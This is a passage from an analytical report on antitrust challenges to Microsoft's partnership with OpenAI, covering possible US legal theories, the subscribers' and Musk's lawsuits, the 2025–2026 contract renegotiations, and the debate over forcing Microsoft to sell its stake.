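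The government would have to define a market and show that the stake would probably reduce competition there. In cloud computing, it would need evidence that Microsoft's investment, rather than Azure's price or quality, kept OpenAI's business from Amazon and Google. In chatbots, it could argue that Microsoft had less reason to compete hard with a company whose profits it shared. Section 7 exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but not if the buyer uses them to lessen competition. The CMA's finding that Microsoft used its position to influence OpenAI's plans would make that defence harder to sustain.

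Private parties can also sue under section 7, but their complaint must allege specific harm. When a group of video gamers sued to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found their complaint inadequate but let them amend it (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2023).

A legal challenge to the exclusive contract alone would not depend on Microsoft's stake. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The government would have to show that the contract closed a substantial part of a market to rivals, and courts have often looked for a share of around 40% or more. The outcome might depend on how the court defined the market. OpenAI would account for a modest part of all cloud spending, but a much larger part of a market limited to the computing that leading AI developers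 buy.

Microsoft could reply, as ITIF did in Britain, that the benefits outweighed any harm. *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, accepts that OpenAI had a persuasive case for raising private capital, but adds that the companies able to finance AI on this scale already dominate technology markets.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals. The government would have to prove that Microsoft had monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it. In cloud computing, it would face the same difficulty as the European Commission under Article 102. The passage of time can also defeat such a case. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, because the agency had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly.

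The FTC also has its own power under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". It can use this power against conduct that violates the Sherman Act and, in its view, some conduct that does not. It would have to show that the exclusivity was unfair and tended to harm competition, and a court could overrule the agency. An order under section 5 could end the exclusive terms, but a successful section 7 case would be the more direct way to make Microsoft sell its stake.

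### The ChatGPT subscribers' lawsuit

On 13 October 2025 a group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers sued Microsoft in a California federal court on behalf of themselves and other customers. They alleged that Microsoft used the exclusive cloud contract to limit OpenAI's computing power, which raised the price of ChatGPT while Microsoft promoted its own chatbot. *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation Complaint* (2025) calls Microsoft OpenAI's "horizontal competitor", meaning a company that sells a competing product. The label matters because Microsoft was also OpenAI's supplier, and courts are generally more suspicious of a restraint between competitors than of one between a supplier and its customer.

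The subscribers wanted three times their losses in damages. They also sought a court order that could include the "divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business, Mealey's reported in *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025). This differed from the campaign's idea of unwinding the partnership. Separating the AI business from the rest of the company would reduce Microsoft's conflict of interest as OpenAI's supplier and rival, but would not by itself cancel Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

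PYMNTS's *Microsoft Hit with Antitrust Lawsuit Over AI Pricing and OpenAI Deal* (2025), which relayed a Reuters report, described the exclusive contract as the alleged means of restricting supply. Some evidence supports this part of the theory. The CMA had found that Microsoft's control of computing affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models. The FTC staff cited an October 2024 article in The Information, which said in its headline that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

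The shortage is harder to connect to what subscribers paid. AI chips were scarce across the industry in 2023, and developers reported waiting months for them at the major clouds, so OpenAI might have struggled to get enough computing even if it had been free to buy elsewhere. ChatGPT Plus also cost $20 a month before and after Microsoft loosened the exclusivity in January 2025. The unchanged price does not disprove the claim, since OpenAI could have used cheaper computing to offer higher usage limits or better models for the same $20. But the subscribers would have to show what they would have received without the restriction.

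Microsoft asked the court in December 2025 to dismiss the case, and the subscribers opposed the motion in January 2026, according to Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Microsoft argued that the alleged injury was indirect and speculative, and that any surviving claims belonged in private arbitration (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The argument about indirect injury is serious because the subscribers paid OpenAI, so they had to trace their losses through its computing costs and pricing decisions. OpenAI, which reportedly considered its own antitrust complaint, would have had fewer causal steps to prove.

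In September 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* described the suit as narrowed, which suggests that other claims survived. At this stage a judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would give these plaintiffs a valid claim, so the dismissal did not establish that the exclusivity was lawful or that it had no effect on ChatGPT's price.

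### Musk's antitrust claims

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and added Microsoft to the case that November. Reuters reported that he accused the two companies of pressing investors not to fund their rivals. He also argued that their exclusive licensing agreement amounted to a merger without regulatory approval, which brought a version of the groups' de facto merger argument before a US court. Musk had a commercial interest in the argument because his own AI company, xAI, competed with OpenAI for investors and customers.

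The trial in spring 2026 concerned a different dispute, over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by building a for-profit business. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed. Dechert (2026), Microsoft's law firm in the case, announced that the judge had dismissed "all claims", including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its duties. But the verdict did not cover the antitrust claims. Eight days later, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase of the case to deal with those claims.

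## How the deal was renegotiated, and what remains

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreements three times between January 2025 and April 2026, although no authority or court ordered Microsoft to change them. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights over OpenAI's computing and technology in return for a large shareholding, a longer licence and an enormous order for Azure. OpenAI became much freer to work with Microsoft's rivals, but Microsoft kept a strong financial interest in OpenAI's success.

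### The observer seat and the right of first refusal

Microsoft's first concession was to give up the board observer seat it had held since the Altman crisis. It did so in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary. OpenAI decided to have no observers and to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead. This ended Microsoft's access to board discussions, and that access had been the main complaint in the groups' letter to the US agencies. Microsoft could still learn a good deal about OpenAI's plans as its cloud supplier and licensee.

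On 21 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusivity over new computing capacity would become a right of first refusal. OpenAI could go to another provider for more computing only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft also agreed to let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Azure.

### The restructuring of October 2025

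OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The two companies announced a settlement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft, which had earlier said it owned no part of OpenAI, exchanged its capped claim on profits for a stake of roughly 27%, which Microsoft (2025) valued at about $135 billion. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised.

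Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud orders, and OpenAI agreed instead to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could also offer products other than its API on any cloud and develop some products jointly with other companies. The API stayed on Azure, except for US national security customers.

Other terms strengthened Microsoft's position. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, under the old contract OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft then risked losing access to later models. The October agreement required an independent panel to verify any such declaration and extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

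The old contract had also expressly barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. The groups did not know this in January 2024, when they asked whether OpenAI had a tacit agreement not to compete with Microsoft. The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, although models it built with OpenAI's technology before AGI was achieved would face limits on computing power.

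### The revision of April 2026

The remaining exclusivity soon caused a dispute. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said their October terms had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests, and it would have to handle any such requests that resulted from the Amazon partnership.

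That left room for argument about Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running AI agents, which Amazon was to offer to its own cloud customers. The Financial Times reported on 18 March that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies, according to The Financial Express' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50b Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal* (2026). Microsoft had begun to loosen the exclusivity fourteen months earlier, but what remained of it still mattered to the company.

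Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI settled the matter on 27 April with an amended agreement:

- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider.
- Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but up to a fixed total, whatever progress it makes towards AGI.
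- Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products appear there first unless Microsoft does not support what they need.

The evidence points to a single revision in 2026, the agreement of 27 April, although some later reports suggest a second. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, wrote in June that the partners had just rewritten their terms, and Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, presented the change as news on 28 July. But the terms Malik listed are those of 27 April. In August, 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also described the April agreement as the latest change.

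### The complaints of 2024 and the current terms

| Complaint | Term in 2023 | Term in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive cloud | OpenAI had to buy all its computing from Microsoft and host its models on Azure alone | OpenAI may buy computing and sell its products anywhere, but products normally reach Azure first and OpenAI has a $250 billion Azure commitment |
| Exclusive licence | Exclusive to Microsoft, though OpenAI kept the same rights; AGI excluded | Non-exclusive, through 2032; models developed after AGI included |
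| Board access | Non-voting observer, from November 2023 | None since July 2024 |
| Profit share | A capped share of profits, and revenue payments in both directions | A stake of roughly 27%, and capped revenue payments from OpenAI through 2030 |
| Weak incentive to compete | Microsoft shared in OpenAI's profits and could not use its research to build AGI alone | Microsoft may build AGI alone, but still gains when OpenAI does well |

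The groups' complaints about exclusivity and the board mostly no longer apply. Part of the exclusivity complaint remains, because the groups had also worried that Microsoft would get OpenAI's models before its rivals. The announcement does not specify how long a product must be on Azure before it can appear elsewhere. A delay of a few hours would hardly matter to Amazon or Google, but they could lose customers if it lasted several months.

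Microsoft's financial interest has changed from a capped share of OpenAI's profits to a shareholding, and may have grown. The FTC staff had put the most Microsoft could receive from those profits at $92 billion, but a shareholding's value has no such limit. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* still put the stake at 27% in April, although new investment in OpenAI would normally reduce that percentage.

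Microsoft accounts for OpenAI as an equity-method investment in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). US accounting rules generally reserve this method for companies that an investor can significantly influence but does not control. This test differs from the tests in competition law, but the accounting treatment is consistent with the CMA's finding of material influence.

### How far the two companies now compete

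OpenAI began using other suppliers well before the last restrictions ended. In March 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave, and by that summer it was also using Google's cloud. In September The Wall Street Journal reported a $300 billion contract with Oracle. Microsoft still had its right of first refusal when OpenAI made these deals, so it probably chose not to supply all the computing OpenAI wanted. OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon on 3 November, six days after the right ended.

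The April revision also opened competition for OpenAI's own customers. Before it, a company that ran on Amazon's cloud generally had to go through Azure to build on OpenAI's API. Windows Central reported that an OpenAI memo, leaked shortly before the revision, described customer demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering". OpenAI had an interest in promoting the deal, but the memo suggests that it had been losing business because of the old restriction.

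Microsoft now develops its own large models. In June 2026 it released seven models under the name MAI, for tasks including coding, image editing and speech. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported in July that Microsoft was using MAI models for some features that had relied on OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, and its GitHub Copilot coding assistant offers models from several of OpenAI's rivals. This is hard to reconcile with the groups' fear that Microsoft would stop developing its own AI, at least for the period after the contract changed.

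Microsoft still has reasons to prefer OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2026 Jay Parikh, who runs one of its engineering groups, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* quotes him as saying this would get "greater value" from Microsoft's spending on AI. A company with a licence to a leading model can save money by using it instead of a competitor's model or its own. The groups described this mechanism, but in this case it affected which tools staff used and did not end a product.

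#### What the 70% estimate measures

Bloomberg calculated that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, the most widely quoted figure on Microsoft's dependence. In April 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $37 billion, up 123% on a year earlier. Assuming this growth continued, Bloomberg estimated AI revenue of about $34 billion for the year to June 2026. Microsoft then disclosed that it had received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in that year, including revenue-share payments, which is 71% of Bloomberg's estimate.

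The $24.1 billion is Microsoft's own figure, but the $34 billion is an estimate. Zitron's critical commentary, *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*, points out that dividing by the $37 billion run rate instead gives about 65%. A run rate projects revenue from a short period over a full year, so it can mislead when a business is growing fast. Both calculations also assume that Microsoft counts everything it receives from OpenAI as AI revenue.

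Much of the $24.1 billion is what OpenAI pays for computing, so the 70% means that OpenAI itself is Microsoft's largest AI customer, not that most of Microsoft's AI customers are buying OpenAI's models. OpenAI's payments came to about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue.

The payments have risen since the exclusivity ended. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, or 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, up from an average of about $6 billion over the previous four quarters. OpenAI may be choosing Azure on its merits, but this is difficult to judge because OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion there whether or not another cloud would now be cheaper.

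### Why the terms changed

Pressure from regulators is a good explanation for why Microsoft gave up its observer seat. It did so less than two weeks after Vestager named the seat among the reasons for the European Commission's review, while the CMA and the FTC were still examining the partnership. Microsoft's executives had worried about regulators before they accepted the seat. Microsoft also lost little by giving it up, since the seat carried no vote.

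Regulatory pressure explains the later changes less well. The CMA was still investigating in January 2025, and Microsoft had reason to show that OpenAI was becoming more independent. But the announcement came on the same day as Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend up to $500 billion on US data centres. OpenAI could hardly have carried out Stargate under full exclusivity. By the time Microsoft made its largest concessions, in October 2025 and April 2026, the British, German and EU merger reviews had all ended without action.

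OpenAI's need for computing is a better explanation for the January change. Altman had complained that Microsoft could not keep up with demand. A right of first refusal let OpenAI seek capacity elsewhere and let Microsoft take the orders it wanted without paying to build for all of them. The need for computing also helps explain why OpenAI wanted the right removed in October, but not why Microsoft agreed.

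Microsoft could hold up the restructuring by refusing consent, and some of OpenAI's investors had made their funding depend on it. In June 2025, while the companies disagreed about how large a stake Microsoft should receive, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour. According to the report, they had considered asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign. OpenAI never announced such a complaint, and it completed the restructuring four months after the report.

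If the report is accurate, competition law may have mattered even though no authority used it against the deal. An exclusive contract is worth less to its holder if the other party might ask the FTC to challenge it, and the FTC already had an open investigation of Microsoft. The campaign helped make that threat credible by arguing the case in public for more than a year. But nobody has published evidence that the threat changed Microsoft's position, and the $250 billion order alone was a substantial reason to compromise.

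The April revision looks like a commercial settlement. OpenAI needed to remove any doubt about its partnership with Amazon. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue and secured payments through 2030 that no longer depended on AGI. Both companies also avoided a lawsuit in which a court might have had to rule on exclusivity.

### Should Microsoft have to sell its stake?

Barnett, whose *Minority Report* treats such partnerships as an efficient division of labour, argues that early antitrust action was unnecessary. Events since 2024 support much of this view. OpenAI found other investors and suppliers, Microsoft built its own models, and the exclusivity ended four years before the 2023 contracts were due to expire. An order to undo the deal in 2024 might have cut off OpenAI's main source of computing power while the alternatives were still small.

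The restrictions may still have done harm while they lasted. For more than three years, rival clouds could not host OpenAI's models, and many businesses chose an AI supplier during that time. OpenAI had unusual bargaining power because it was the best-known AI company in the world and investors were competing to fund it. A smaller developer with the same contract might not have been able to renegotiate. Authorities could also have challenged the exclusivity alone, without undoing the whole partnership.

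Sumit Sharma took the opposite position in 2026 in Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, calling on the FTC to unwind such cross-holdings. The concern is that a company competes less hard against a business it partly owns. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

As a simplified example, suppose Microsoft and OpenAI are competing for a customer who would bring the winner $100 in revenue and $40 in profit. If Microsoft wins, it earns $40. If OpenAI wins, it pays Microsoft a share of the revenue, which press reports have put at 20%, or $20. Microsoft's 27% stake entitles it to another $5.40 of the remaining $20 profit. Microsoft therefore gains $25.40 even if it loses the customer, so winning is worth only $14.60 more.

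In this example, most of the effect comes from the revenue share, so making Microsoft sell its stake would leave much of the problem in place until the payments end. But the cap on those payments weakens the effect. If OpenAI is certain to reach the cap before 2030, an extra sale brings Microsoft its money sooner but does not increase the total. Microsoft would then gain only the $10.80 from its stake when OpenAI won the customer, and $29.20 more than that if it won the customer itself.

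Microsoft may not behave this way. Its sales staff have their own targets, and it may value a direct relationship with a customer far above the immediate profit. The release of the MAI models suggests that the stake has not stopped Microsoft from competing, though it might have competed harder without the stake. The FTC would need evidence from pricing decisions or internal documents to tell whether it would have. A forced sale would also require finding buyers for a holding worth more than $100 billion. If Amazon or Google bought it, the same conflict would move to another cloud company. A gradual sale to many investors after OpenAI listed on the stock market would avoid that.

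Since the restructuring, the Open Markets Institute's European website has posted the letter about a different deal, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The institute's 2024 demand that governments nullify exclusive partnerships would now change little at OpenAI, because Microsoft and OpenAI cancelled the exclusive terms themselves. Its broader proposals to separate cloud computing from the largest platforms and make cloud companies serve every customer on equal terms would still change Microsoft's position, whether or not it kept its shares in OpenAI.
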